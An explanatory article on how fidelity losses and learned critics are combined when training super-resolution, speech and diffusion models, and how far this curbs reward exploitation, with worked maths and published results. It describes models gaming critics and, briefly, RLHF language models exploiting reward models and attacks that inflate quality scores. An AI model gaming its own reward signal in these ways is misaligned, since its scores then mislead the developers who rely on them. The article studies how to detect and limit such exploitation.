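# Does combining fidelity losses with learned critics prevent reward exploitation?

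## Fidelity losses, learned critics and reward exploitation

Models that enlarge photographs, compress music or clean up noisy speech often learn from both a fidelity loss and a critic. The fidelity loss penalises differences between each output and a known correct version, such as the original photograph. The critic scores how good or realistic the output seems. Engineers combine the two because each partly offsets the other's weakness. A model trained on the fidelity loss alone tends to produce dull or blurred outputs, while a model trained on the critic alone can exploit the reward by producing outputs that score well but look or sound bad. Whether the fidelity loss prevents this exploitation or only reduces it depends on the balance between the two and on what each measures.

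Minimising squared error causes blur because it favours the average of the possible answers. Suppose that a lost pixel was either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability, and that the input gives no clue which. A guess of 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5, while a guess of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, so a model that minimises squared error learns to predict grey. *Context Encoders* (2016), an early paper on filling holes in images, gave this explanation for its blurry fills and added a critic to sharpen them. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (Ledig, Theis and colleagues, 2016) made the same argument about super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small image and restoring its detail. Many textures are compatible with the small image, and their pixel-by-pixel average is smooth. *LTX-Video* (2025), which describes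 a video generator, reports that squared error also often gives blurry results at high compression rates.

Critics used on their own fail in more varied ways. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator to raise its scores from several automatic judges, with no correct image to compare against. Training on a score that predicts human preference pushed the pictures towards over-saturated colour. Training on an object detector's score gave bare scenes with the requested object in the middle. Under every scoring scheme, the generator also produced malformed shapes, including duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head. In restoration work, a critic that receives only the output can also give a high score to a sharp, realistic picture of the wrong face.

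### The signals and their failure

A *fidelity loss*, or grounded loss, compares a model's output with a known correct answer. For super-resolution, developers usually shrink a photograph, have the model enlarge it, and measure the pixel error against the original. After training, the model enlarges photographs that have no known original, so the loss can't be computed, and any restraint in the output comes from what the model learned during training.

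A *learned critic* is a neural network that scores a model's outputs, and those scores are used to train the model. A *fixed critic*, such as the human-preference scorer in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, does not change while the model trains against it. A *co-trained critic* keeps learning from the model's newest outputs. The standard example is the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to distinguish real images from the model's images while the model learns to make them harder to tell apart.

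A *hand-built metric* is a quality formula that people designed. PESQ, a 2001 standard for rating telephone speech, passes a clean recording and a degraded one through a model of human hearing and converts the differences into a predicted listener rating from 1 to 5. A speech model can exploit flaws in this model of hearing to raise its score, much as it could with a learned critic, even though PESQ uses the correct signal as a fidelity loss does.

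*Reward exploitation*, or reward hacking, occurs when the critic's errors allow its score to rise without a matching rise in the quality that the score stands for. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from simulated traffic. A controller rewarded for average speed learns to make self-driving cars block the highway on-ramps, which raises the average because highway traffic flows freely while the drivers on the ramps are stuck. *GDRO* (2026) describes a case in image generation, where the reward came from a text-reading program. The generator reached the maximum reward of 1.0 by making the lettering so dominant that it crowded out the rest of the picture.

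Definitions in the literature differ over how bad the outcome must be. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, require poor performance on the true reward, while *Correlated Proxies* requires performance worse than that of a base policy, which in the traffic case is ordinary human driving. The broader definition above also covers a model whose score rises while its real quality stays the same. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if a model may adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures, a proxy reward can be completely safe to maximise only in trivial cases, where the proxy or the true reward is constant. This result is a good reason to restrain the model, for example with a fidelity loss, as well as to improve the critic.

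### The combined objective

The usual recipe adds the two signals with weights:

total loss = *a* × (fidelity loss) − *w* × (critic's score)

Training lowers the total until *a* times the gradient of the fidelity loss equals *w* times the gradient of the critic's score. (A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a quantity changes as the output changes.) The result therefore depends on the ratio of the weighted gradients. Multiplying both weights by a hundred doesn't change where training stops, and it barely changes the route there, because Adam, the most common training algorithm, cancels out the overall scale of a loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) relied on this property when comparing critics.

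Raw weights from different papers are therefore not comparable. Ledig and colleagues gave their discriminator a weight of 0.001. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Perception-Distortion Balanced Super-Resolution*, list common settings of 0.01 for pixel error, 1 for error in the features of an image-recognition network and 0.005 for the discriminator. *Images are Worth Variable Length of Representations* (2025), on an image encoder, uses a discriminator weight of 0.0000000005. Even so small a weight doesn't show that the discriminator hardly mattered, because its effect depends on how the losses are scaled. Pixel values may run from 0 to 255 or from −1 to 1, and this choice alone changes a squared error by a factor of about 16,000. Some programs sum the error over all pixels and others average it. Ledig and colleagues multiplied their feature error by about 0.006 to bring it into line with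 pixel error. Without that step, a discriminator weight of 0.001 would have been about 160 times weaker relative to the feature error. Some developers avoid the problem by balancing the gradients directly.

Within one set-up, however, a tenfold increase in the discriminator's weight turned a useful critic into a harmful one, with the fidelity loss active throughout. In *Images are Worth Variable Length of Representations*, a weight of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ improved fine detail and slightly lowered the average pixel error. Larger weights, up to 5 × 10⁻⁹, made a dog's fur look sharper still, but they also introduced invented content and distorted shapes, and the pixel error eventually rose above that of the model with no discriminator.

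### How far a critic's error can move the output

A one-number example shows why a fidelity loss restrains exploitation without ending it. Let *x* be the output, perhaps the brightness of a pixel, and let *x\** be the correct value. Suppose the critic has an error: its score goes up by *g* for each unit of extra brightness, although the brightness does nothing for real quality. With *a* = 1, training minimises

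(*x* − *x\**)² − *w*·*g*·*x*

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(*x* − *x\**) = *w*·*g*, and so *x* = *x\** + *w*·*g*/2. The output comes to rest at a distance of *w*·*g*/2 from the correct value. For *g* = 4:

| Critic weight *w* | Shift from the correct value | Fidelity cost | Unearned rise in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

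The shift disappears only if the critic has no weight or no error. Around the correct value the squared error is almost flat, so a small first step barely increases it, while the score rises in proportion to the step. Some exploitation therefore always improves the combined objective, though it may be too small to notice. Research on attacks against image-quality scores studies changes this small. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) defines a successful attack as one that stays within a fixed distance of the original image and raises the score without improving the visible quality. The image looks almost the same to a viewer, but the score misleads anyone who relies on it. At *w* = 1 in the table, however, the picture itself has changed.

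Real outputs have millions of dimensions, and a fidelity loss does not constrain them all equally. If the loss gives a direction weight *a*, the shift in that direction is *w*·*g*/(2*a*), which grows as *a* shrinks. In a direction that the loss does not measure at all, the effective *a* is zero, and no weight on the critic, however small, is safe. In audio, for example, a magnitude spectrogram records how much energy a sound has at each pitch and moment but loses the phase, which is the timing of the waves within each pitch. *Msanii* (2023) notes the same loss in mel spectrograms, which are derived from magnitude spectrograms. A loss on magnitudes therefore does not directly resist a critic's error about phase. Similarly, SI-SDR, a common measure of distortion in speech, ignores overall scale, so a loss built on it does not constrain the volume. In practice, the model's architecture, the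 length of training or another loss term may still limit the shift in such directions.

The fidelity loss can also fail to restrain the model when the critic's error grows faster than the squared distance. If the error in the example grew as the cube of the distance *d* instead of linearly, the total would be *d*² − 0.1*d*³. The fidelity term dominates near the correct value, so the total rises until *d* is about 6.7. It then falls without limit, and beyond *d* = 10 it is lower than at the correct answer. A model that starts close and takes small steps may never cross the peak, but one large update could carry it over. Reducing *w* moves the peak further out but does not remove it.

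A critic with a bounded score cannot cause this kind of runaway. At the optimum of the combined objective, the weighted fidelity loss cannot exceed *w* times the range of the score, because otherwise the correct answer would give a better value of the objective. For a score that runs from 1 to 5, with *w* = 0.1 and *a* = 1, the fidelity loss is at most 0.4. The bound covers only what the fidelity loss measures, so a phase error could still be large.

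### The counterpart in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same problem but uses a different restraint. People rank a language model's responses, developers train a reward model (a learned critic) to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to raise the reward model's score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, subtracts a KL penalty from that score. The penalty grows as the model's output distribution moves away from a reference model's. Without it, the model may exploit the reward model's errors, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call limiting divergence from the reference model the consensus recipe. A fidelity loss keeps each output close to a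 correct answer, whereas a KL penalty keeps the model close to an earlier model, which may itself be wrong. Runaway exploitation is also possible with a KL penalty, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reward errors whose extreme values are too common.

### Telling exploitation from a trade-off

The sign of exploitation is a critic's score that keeps rising while scores fall on an independent evaluation, meaning a listening test, a viewing test or a metric not used in training. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this clearly with language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its scores. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. At first the large model's score rose too, so the early gains were real.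 Later it fell while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. Because quality can rise before it falls, a comparison at a single critic weight can mislead, and comparing several weights or several points in training is much more informative.

A drop in fidelity does not by itself show exploitation. In the super-resolution study by Ledig and colleagues, the network trained on pixel error alone set the record on PSNR, a standard measure of pixel accuracy. The network trained with a discriminator scored lower on PSNR, but viewers rated its images much higher, and its ratings were closer to those of the original images than any earlier method's. This is an ordinary trade-off between accuracy and perceived quality, and a mathematical limit called the perception-distortion bound makes part of the loss of accuracy unavoidable.

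*Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of a speech-cleaning model with and without PESQ as an extra training term beside its ordinary losses. With the strongest PESQ term, the PESQ score rose from 2.91 to 3.73, while fidelity, measured by SI-SDR, fell from 19.43 to 7.70 decibels. Super-resolution shows the same pattern of one score rising as fidelity falls. But here listeners ranked the version without PESQ first and the version with the strongest PESQ term last, which makes this exploitation rather than a trade-off like the super-resolution result.

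The test depends on a reliable judge. Viewers who never see the original can say which image they like, but they cannot tell whether a crisp detail is false. Automatic metrics may also share the critic's errors. de Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounts for 91% of the variation in COVL, a popular composite measure of speech quality, so a better COVL score after training on PESQ provides little independent evidence of improvement. Hong and colleagues tested eight existing image scorers on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. Counting ties as half, the scorers rated the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

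A quality score that performs well on existing images may still be unsafe to train on. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) reports that neural quality scores outperform the older formulas but are more vulnerable to attacks that inflate them. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested quality measures more directly in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They trained networks on eleven measures, for four tasks that included super-resolution and compression, and had people judge the resulting images.

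## Super-resolution trained with a discriminator

Super-resolution is a good first test of the combined objective, because developers have the correct image during training and because theory puts an upper limit on how much accuracy a network must give up to produce realistic output. The network usually makes a photograph four times wider and four times taller, so it must produce 16 pixels for each one it receives. Suppose the photograph was shrunk by averaging each four-by-four block. All 12,870 arrangements of eight black and eight white pixels would then become the same mid-grey pixel. Most of these arrangements look like noise and would be rare in photographs, but horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and a sharp edge are all plausible. Their average, which minimises expected squared error, is close to flat grey.

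### What realism has to cost

For a single pixel, avoiding the average can double the expected squared error. Suppose again that black (−1) and white (+1) are equally likely and that the input gives no clue. A network that always answers 0 has a squared error of 1. A network that answers black or white at random is right half the time, with an error of 0, and wrong half the time, with an error of 2² = 4, so its average error is 2.

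| Network's answer | Average squared error | Ideal observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always grey (0) | 1 | 100% |
| Always white (+1) | 2 | 75% |
| Black or white at random | 2 | 50% |

The observer in the last column knows how often real pixels are black or white, and must say whether a given pixel is real or came from the network. The observer can always identify a grey pixel as the network's, but can only guess when the network chooses black or white at random. Random answers double the squared error of grey ones, which lowers PSNR by 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 decibels. Always answering white lowers PSNR by the same amount but remains detectable, so losing accuracy doesn't guarantee realism.

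Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this result. They define distortion as the average difference between the output and the original, and perceptual quality as how close the distribution of outputs is to that of real images. The second definition doesn't depend on whether any particular output is correct. Their theorem shows that as the limit on distortion tightens, the best perceptual quality any method can reach stays the same or gets worse. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains the intuition, which is that a stricter limit leaves fewer models to choose from.

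The theorem holds for every measure of distortion, including error in the features of an image-recognition network, although the conflict is milder for some measures than for others. Changing the measure can change only how the outputs look wrong. Blau and Michaeli removed noise from pictures of handwritten digits, a few of which were blank, by choosing the most likely original instead of averaging the possible originals. This avoided blur, but more of the restored pictures came out blank as the noise increased.

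For squared error, they also proved that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest achievable error. Picking at random from the possible originals, in proportion to their probability, gives exactly twice that error, because the truth and the random pick vary around the average by the same amount and the two errors add up. Often a smaller increase is enough. Suppose that the input does contain a clue to the pixel's colour, which is right 90% of the time and points to black and white equally often. Answering 0.8 or −0.8 then gives the lowest possible squared error, 0.36. A network that always answers with the indicated colour produces black and white in the right proportions, and its error is 0.4, which is less than half a decibel worse.

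Some fall in PSNR is therefore expected as images become more realistic, but the bound also limits how large a fall realism requires. If the squared error rises to well over twice that of a network trained for accuracy, realism cannot account for all of the increase. The speech model described earlier lost almost 12 decibels of SI-SDR when trained on PESQ, far more than realism would explain. A smaller drop is less conclusive, because a network can also lose 2 decibels by adding malformed detail.

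In principle, the discriminator's weight sets the trade-off between accuracy and realism. Blau and Michaeli trained denoising networks with weights from 0 to 0.3, and the outputs moved gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate as the weight increased. But they measured realism with the discriminator's own final loss, so this experiment could not have revealed errors that the discriminator missed. The theory is still used, mainly in compression, where file size becomes a third quantity in the trade-off (*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, 2026).

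### The SRGAN and ESRGAN losses

Ledig and colleagues called their network with a discriminator SRGAN. Its loss has two terms:

SRGAN loss = content loss + 0.001 × adversarial loss

The adversarial loss is −log *D*, where *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a real photograph. It is zero when the discriminator is certain that the output is real, and grows without limit as *D* approaches zero. The content loss is the fidelity loss. In the final version, it compares the output with the original in a deep layer of VGG, an image-recognition network, and includes no pixel error. The network trained on squared pixel error only at the start, for a million updates, before another 200,000 with the new loss.

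Ledig and colleagues also trained versions with other content losses, and asked 26 people to rate the results from 1 to 5. These are the scores on Set14, a standard set of 14 test images:

| Training loss | PSNR (dB) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 28.49 | 2.98 |
| Shallow-layer feature error | 27.19 | 3.15 |
| Pixel error and discriminator | 26.92 | 3.43 |
| Shallow-layer feature error and discriminator | 26.44 | 3.57 |
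| Deep-layer feature error and discriminator (SRGAN) | 26.02 | 3.72 |

The ratings rise at every step as PSNR falls. The ordering is less clear on another set of only five images, where SRGAN was rated 3.58, below the other two versions with a discriminator. On a set of 100 images, SRGAN had a lower PSNR than bicubic interpolation, a simple formula for enlarging images (25.16 against 25.94 decibels), but a higher rating (3.56 against 1.47).

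Across the three test sets, SRGAN's PSNR was 2.4 to 2.7 decibels below that of the network trained on pixel error, which fits the predicted tradeoff between PSNR and realism. SRGAN lost most of the PSNR that perfect realism was predicted to require, but viewers still rated the original photographs higher, at 4.46 on the set of 100. Some of the shortfall was visible as minor artifacts, which Ledig and colleagues found in a minority of the images from the version that combined pixel error with a discriminator. They attributed the artifacts to competition between the two losses, and warned that invented detail may make such methods less suitable for medicine and surveillance.

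Wang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *ESRGAN*, put pixel error back into the loss:

ESRGAN loss = feature error + 0.005 × adversarial loss + 0.01 × pixel error

ESRGAN measures pixel error as the absolute difference instead of SRGAN's squared difference. Its feature error uses VGG's values before the network sets the negative ones to zero. In one test image, only about 11% of the values in a deep layer were nonzero after that step, which left little for the loss to compare. Using the later values also made the outputs too dark. SRGAN's discriminator estimates whether a single image is real, while ESRGAN's estimates whether a real image looks more realistic than the average generated one, and whether a generated image looks less realistic than the average real one. Wang and colleagues found that this change to the discriminator sharpened edges and added texture.

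Wang and colleagues also trained ESRGAN on pixel error alone before introducing the discriminator, partly so that the discriminator would receive reasonable images from the start and could learn to judge texture. ESRGAN avoided some of SRGAN's mistakes, such as adding wrinkles to a face. But its outputs still contained what the paper calls unpleasant artifacts, even though training with the discriminator also penalized feature error and pixel error throughout.

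Their remedy was to blend the network with its own starting point. The pixel-trained network and the GAN-trained network have the same architecture, so every parameter in one has a counterpart in the other. The blend takes a weighted average of each pair:

blended parameter = (1 − *α*) × pixel-trained parameter + *α* × GAN-trained parameter

At *α* = 0 this gives the accurate, blurry network, and at *α* = 1 the sharp one. Wang and colleagues tried steps of 0.2 and found that intermediate values removed artifacts while keeping much of the texture. Averaging the two networks' output images worked less well, because the results were either too blurry or still had artifacts. Blending parameters also lets a developer adjust the balance after training by looking at the results, instead of training a new network for every pair of loss weights. However, a blended network may not be the best possible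 at its level of accuracy.

### The 2018 PIRM challenge

The PIRM challenge, a competition in fourfold super-resolution, tested how well developers could choose the balance. *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution* (Blau, Mechrez and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and the results from 21 teams. The organisers divided entries into three regions by root-mean-square error (RMSE) in grey levels, with upper limits of 11.5, 12.5 and 16 for regions 1, 2 and 3. The entry with the lowest perceptual index won each region. The index combines two automatic scores of how natural an image looks, both computed without the original.

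The team that won region 1 published its weights. Vasu, Thekke Madam and Rajagopalan (2018), in *Analyzing Perception-Distortion Tradeoff using Enhanced Perceptual Super-resolution Network*, started from EDSR, an existing network trained for accuracy, and added feature error with a weight of 1 and a discriminator. Their results on the challenge's validation images were:

| Version | Pixel-error weight | Discriminator weight | RMSE | Perceptual index |
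|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | Pixel error only | None | 10.89 | 5.04 |
| Region 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 11.49 | 2.95 |
| Region 2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 12.41 | 2.39 |
| Region 3 | 0.0005 | 0.6 | 15.36 | 2.07 |

The first 0.6 grey levels of extra error improved the index by about 2.1 points, while the last 3 improved it by only 0.3. Blau and Michaeli's theorem predicts this pattern: starting from the most accurate network, a small increase in error improves realism a lot, but further increases improve it much less. Cutting the pixel-error weight by a factor of 40, as Vasu and colleagues did between regions 2 and 3, can therefore add a lot of error for little benefit.

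The outcome depended on the network as well as the weights. Vasu and colleagues also trained a smaller network, and the weights that put the larger one in region 1 (0.05 and 0.4) put the smaller one in region 2, with an RMSE of 12.47. When they tuned the smaller network for region 1, its index was 4.15, compared with 2.95 for the larger network at almost the same RMSE. A better network can thus improve realism without giving up any more accuracy. All the versions look slightly better than they should in this comparison, because Vasu and colleagues kept the training checkpoints with the lowest index.

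On the final test images, a variant of ESRGAN won region 3 with an index of 1.98 and an RMSE of 15.30. Another team's entry had nearly the same index, 2.04, with an RMSE of 13.17, or about a quarter less squared error. The winner's error also looks excessive against the factor-of-two bound. EDSR's RMSE on these images was about 10.7, so perfectly realistic outputs were possible at √2 times that, about 15.1, or perhaps lower. The winner's RMSE was higher than this, yet its images were far from perfectly realistic. When 35 people rated the leading entries from "definitely fake" to "definitely real", no entry received a large share of "definitely real" votes.

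The winning team, Wang and colleagues, had also adapted its entry to the index. They added the images used to learn the index to their training data. To meet the limits on error, they raised the pixel-error weight to as much as 10, a thousand times its usual value. For regions 1 and 2 they averaged finished images because this gave a better index, although they thought blending the parameters looked better. Choosing a method for its score over one they preferred by eye is a mild form of exploitation by the developers themselves. Training a network directly on such a scorer would optimize for the score far more strongly.

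The human ratings support the index only for coarse comparisons. Across the leading entries, the rank correlation between the index and the ratings was 0.83, but within a region their rankings often differed. The raters never saw the originals, so the ratings do not measure fidelity. The averages also hid large differences between images. On a picture of carved stone, raters preferred the entries from region 3, which supplied convincing texture. On a picture of a building, the same entries distorted the structure, and the accurate but usually blurry EDSR looked better.

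### Artifacts that the fidelity loss leaves behind

At least some of ESRGAN's extra error was unnecessary for realism, because LDL, a method that Liang, Zeng and Zhang published in 2022, reduced it without making the images less realistic. LDL adds a loss meant to separate artifacts from real detail by their local statistics, so that training can suppress the artifacts without removing the detail. In *Auto-Encoded Supervision for Perceptual Image Super-Resolution*, Lee, Hyun and colleagues (2024) compared LDL with earlier training methods and with their own method, AESOP, on two network designs. The table gives their results on the DIV2K validation photographs. LPIPS measures the difference between an output and its original in the features of an image-recognition network, and lower is better.

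| Network design | Training method | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRDB | ESRGAN | 28.18 | 0.1154 |
| RRDB | LDL | 28.82 | 0.0999 |
| RRDB | AESOP | 29.08 | 0.0977 |
| SwinIR | Usual losses with discriminator | 28.78 | 0.1038 |
| SwinIR | LDL | 29.12 | 0.0944 |
| SwinIR | AESOP | 29.14 | 0.0893 |

LDL improved both measures on both designs. Extra training data does not explain its lead over ESRGAN, because in a similar comparison by Sun and colleagues, LDL did better on both measures with 800 training photographs than ESRGAN did with more than 3,000. So part of ESRGAN's error contributed to neither accuracy nor realism, and the pixel error in its loss had failed to remove it. LPIPS is not a fully independent measure, because it resembles the feature error that all of these methods train on, but PSNR also improved.

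Wasted error can arise without exploitation. A rising critic score is part of the usual sign of exploitation, but it is hard to interpret here because the discriminator changes throughout training. Wang and colleagues saw artifacts even in networks trained on pixel error alone, where they came from batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. They found these artifacts more likely when a discriminator was present, and removed the layer from ESRGAN.

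The optimiser can also cause poor results. Sun and colleagues trained a network with four different weightings of pixel error against a combined feature and discriminator loss, and tested it on city scenes. With the standard Adam algorithm, one weighting beat two of the others on both PSNR and LPIPS, so changing the weights did not simply trade one metric for the other. They attribute this to opposing gradients from the two sets of losses, which can leave training stuck at a poor compromise.

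They then alternated Adam with an evolutionary search, which mixes the parameters of networks trained at different balances, adds random noise and keeps the better results. With the same losses, PSNR rose by 0.5 to 1.9 decibels and LPIPS improved at all four balances. Because only the optimiser changed, any errors that disappeared are weak evidence of a fault in the critic.

Super-resolution still needs the fidelity loss. Sun and colleagues write that training on the adversarial loss alone is in practice "unstable and impossible". Better training methods might fix the instability, but a discriminator that is given only the output would still accept an unrelated photograph. Other fields may not need a fidelity loss, since at least one audio codec improved when its developers removed the reconstruction loss.

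### Why a stronger pixel loss is not the answer

Raising the weight on pixel error to reduce artifacts also suppresses legitimate texture. Lee and colleagues consider an ideal network that picks at random from the sharp images that fit the input. Its outputs are all valid, but the pixel loss penalises them because they rarely match the one original in the training set pixel for pixel.

Lee and colleagues split squared error into two parts that a network can change: the squared distance between its average output and the true average, and the variance of its outputs around their own average. In the one-pixel example, the network that outputs random values has the right average (0), but its variance adds 1 to the error. The network that always outputs white has no variance, but its average is off by 1, which also adds 1 to the error. The pixel loss therefore penalizes a harmless random texture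 as much as a systematic error. A low weight on pixel error, such as ESRGAN's 0.01, protects the texture but also weakens the correction of systematic errors.

AESOP is designed to penalise only the systematic part of the error. Lee and colleagues first train an auto-encoder, a network that shrinks a full-size image to the size of the small input and then enlarges it. Because they train it on pixel error, it keeps the edges that the small image determines and averages away the unpredictable texture. They then freeze it, pass both the output and the original through it, and compare the two results instead of the raw images. This comparison does not push towards blur in the same way, so they could give it a weight of 1 instead of 0.01.

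Their ablation on the DIV2K photographs, with LDL as the baseline, improved accuracy clearly and perceptual quality slightly. PSNR rose from 28.82 to 29.08 decibels, while DISTS, another feature-based score for which lower is better, fell from 0.0526 to 0.0518. A version that did not train the auto-encoder's first half to reproduce the small image had the highest PSNR, 29.15, but no gain in DISTS. Blurring both images before comparing them takes less computation, but its PSNR of 28.75 was slightly worse than the baseline. Blurring removes predictable edges along with the texture, so the network gets less guidance than it could use.

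AESOP also has a weakness as a restraint on the critic. On the single pixel with no clue, the auto-encoder would turn both black and white into grey, so the new loss would penalise neither the network that always outputs white nor the one that outputs black or white at random. If the discriminator wrongly scored white higher, this loss would not correct the bias. In the full method, the feature error still compares texture with the original, and most of the restraint has to come from that term.

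Lee and colleagues also shrank their outputs and compared them with the small inputs. On the SwinIR design, agreement rose from 48.1 decibels with LDL to 49.9 with AESOP. A developer could run this check on any photograph because it doesn't need the original. But it can only catch detail that contradicts the input, so all 12,870 arrangements of the black and white block would pass.

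## Super-resolution tuned against image-quality scorers

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to tune already trained super-resolution models, with an existing image-quality scorer as the critic. Most of these scorers, unlike a discriminator, stay fixed during tuning, so the model can keep making any error that raises its score. The models are mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the small image. Different noise produces different enlargements of the same photograph, and tuning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

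### What the scorers measure

A full-reference scorer, such as PSNR or LPIPS, compares the output with the original, so it acts as a fidelity loss when used in a reward. A no-reference scorer receives only the output. Two of them, MUSIQ and MANIQA, are neural networks that predict how people would rate an image. A third, CLIPIQA, uses CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to measure whether a picture fits "good photo" better than "bad photo". No-reference scorers work on photographs with no known original, but they can't measure whether a crisp detail matches the real scene.

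Most scorers also reduce the picture to one number, which can hide a small defect. Suppose the score is the average quality of all the patches in an image, and training ruins a patch covering 2% of it, cutting its quality from 0.7 to 0.2. The average falls by 0.01. If the same training also makes the rest of the image slightly crisper, raising the quality of every other patch by 0.02, the score still rises, even if the ruined patch shows a face. Real scorers are more complicated, but *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in CLIPIQA and MANIQA, which gave a subtly distorted image about the same high score as the original, while people rated it much lower.

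Training on whole-image scores can still improve specific parts of an image. *DP²O-SR* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used only whole-image scores, some of them full-reference. In one example, the veins of an insect's wing became sharper and closer to the original, while the reflections on its head hardly changed.

### Rewards without a reference

Liu and colleagues tuned three diffusion models, DiffBIR, SeeSR and DiT4SR, with CLIPIQA as the reward, and describe no additional fidelity term. They tested each model on four sets of real photographs. CLIPIQA rose in all twelve cases, while the no-reference scores MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE fell in all twelve. LPIPS worsened in all six cases that had originals for comparison. The pictures had local artifacts and an unrealistic "painterly" look. DiT4SR showed the same pattern under three different training algorithms, including DPO. DPO's loss measures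 every change relative to the starting model, so a reference model in the loss was not enough to prevent exploitation.

Their remedy was a better critic, for which they first built FGR-30k, a dataset of 30,000 images with local damage. They degraded clean photographs, restored them with several diffusion models, and pasted regions of the restored versions back into the clean originals. Some regions were random shapes and others followed the outlines of objects. For each image they also computed a map of the damage from differences in pixels and in the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network.

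The new reward model, FinPercep-RM, adds a decoder to CLIPIQA's network. The decoder predicts the damage map, and the model multiplies its deepest features by this map before computing the overall score, so a local defect affects the score directly. The model is also trained to rank the original above the patched image, and the patched image above the full restoration. It uses the originals only during training, and its only input when scoring the generator's work is the output itself.

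Using the full reward model from the start made the generator's training unstable, so Liu and colleagues introduced it in stages. The generator trains first against plain CLIPIQA, then against a version with a small decoder, and then against larger versions. They call this a co-evolutionary curriculum, but the reward model trains on FGR-30k rather than on the generator's newest outputs. The generator therefore trains against a series of fixed, increasingly demanding critics, not a critic that is trained alongside it.

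The table gives their results for DiT4SR on RealLQ250, a set of real photographs without originals.

| Reward | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.83 | 0.632 |
| CLIPIQA | 70.46 | 0.615 |
| FinPercep-RM, full method | 73.46 | 0.658 |
| Damage maps from pixel differences only | 72.12 | 0.638 |
| Score and map added instead of multiplied | 72.33 | 0.650 |
| No curriculum | 71.98 | 0.645 |
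| Curriculum that changes loss weights, not network size | 72.84 | 0.648 |

Every variant beat the starting model, but removing the curriculum cut the MUSIQ gain from 1.62 points to 0.15. By this measure, a more discerning critic therefore helped little until the generator could learn from it.

People also judged the full method, preferring the tuned DiT4SR to the untuned one in 78.9% of comparisons for realism and 76.8% for fidelity. This is good evidence that the finer reward improved the pictures. The study did not include the model tuned on CLIPIQA, so the evidence that CLIPIQA was exploited comes from the other scorers and example images. I still think that evidence is strong because all twelve cases agree.

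A specialised scorer may have new weaknesses. *DISRQAD* (2026), a benchmark of quality scorers on super-resolution images, fine-tuned ten scorers on such images and found that simple fine-tuning made them less reliable on other kinds of distortion. A generator trained against such a scorer could drift towards those distortions.

### Adding a reference to the reward

Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO-SR*, kept the model and training method the same and changed only the reward. Their fidelity term was PSNR, and the rest of the reward was the average of MUSIQ and MANIQA. In the standard version, PSNR's weight equals the share of the image that is smooth, and the no-reference scorers get the remainder. LPIPS, DISTS and CLIPIQA were not part of any reward. These are the results on RealSR, a set of 100 real photographs with originals:

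| Reward | LPIPS (lower is better) | DISTS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | CLIPIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.2689 | 0.2001 | 69.06 | 0.6617 |
| PSNR only | 0.2642 | 0.1978 | 67.68 | 0.6359 |
| No-reference scorers only | 0.2866 | 0.2102 | 69.80 | 0.6914 |
| Both, weighted 0.5 each | 0.2660 | 0.1979 | 68.42 | 0.6331 |
| Both, weighted by image content | 0.2675 | 0.1980 | 69.42 | 0.6760 |

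Without PSNR, the outputs moved away from the originals while both no-reference scores rose. This could be exploitation or the ordinary trade-off between accuracy and realism. The rise in CLIPIQA slightly favours the trade-off explanation, but CLIPIQA may share errors with the scorers in the reward, and the comparison had no human judges. At equal weights, the fidelity term dominated, and MUSIQ ended below its starting value even though the reward included it.

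Wu and colleagues also gave each side a weight of 0.5, but got a very different result. Their fidelity half uses LPIPS and two other learned comparisons with the original, but not PSNR. On RealSR, their smaller model gained 2.7 points of MUSIQ but lost 1.1 decibels of PSNR, while their larger model gained 3.2 points and lost only 0.1 decibels. The smaller model also got worse on two of the three fidelity measures in the reward on RealSR, so including a measure in the reward does not guarantee that it improves.

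This is partly because a weight means something different here. Both groups rescale each score from 0 to 1 across the outputs for the same input. If those outputs span 0.2 decibels in PSNR and 10 points in MUSIQ, the two ranges count equally. The weight sets how much fidelity matters when ranking the outputs, but does not directly limit how far they can all move from the original.

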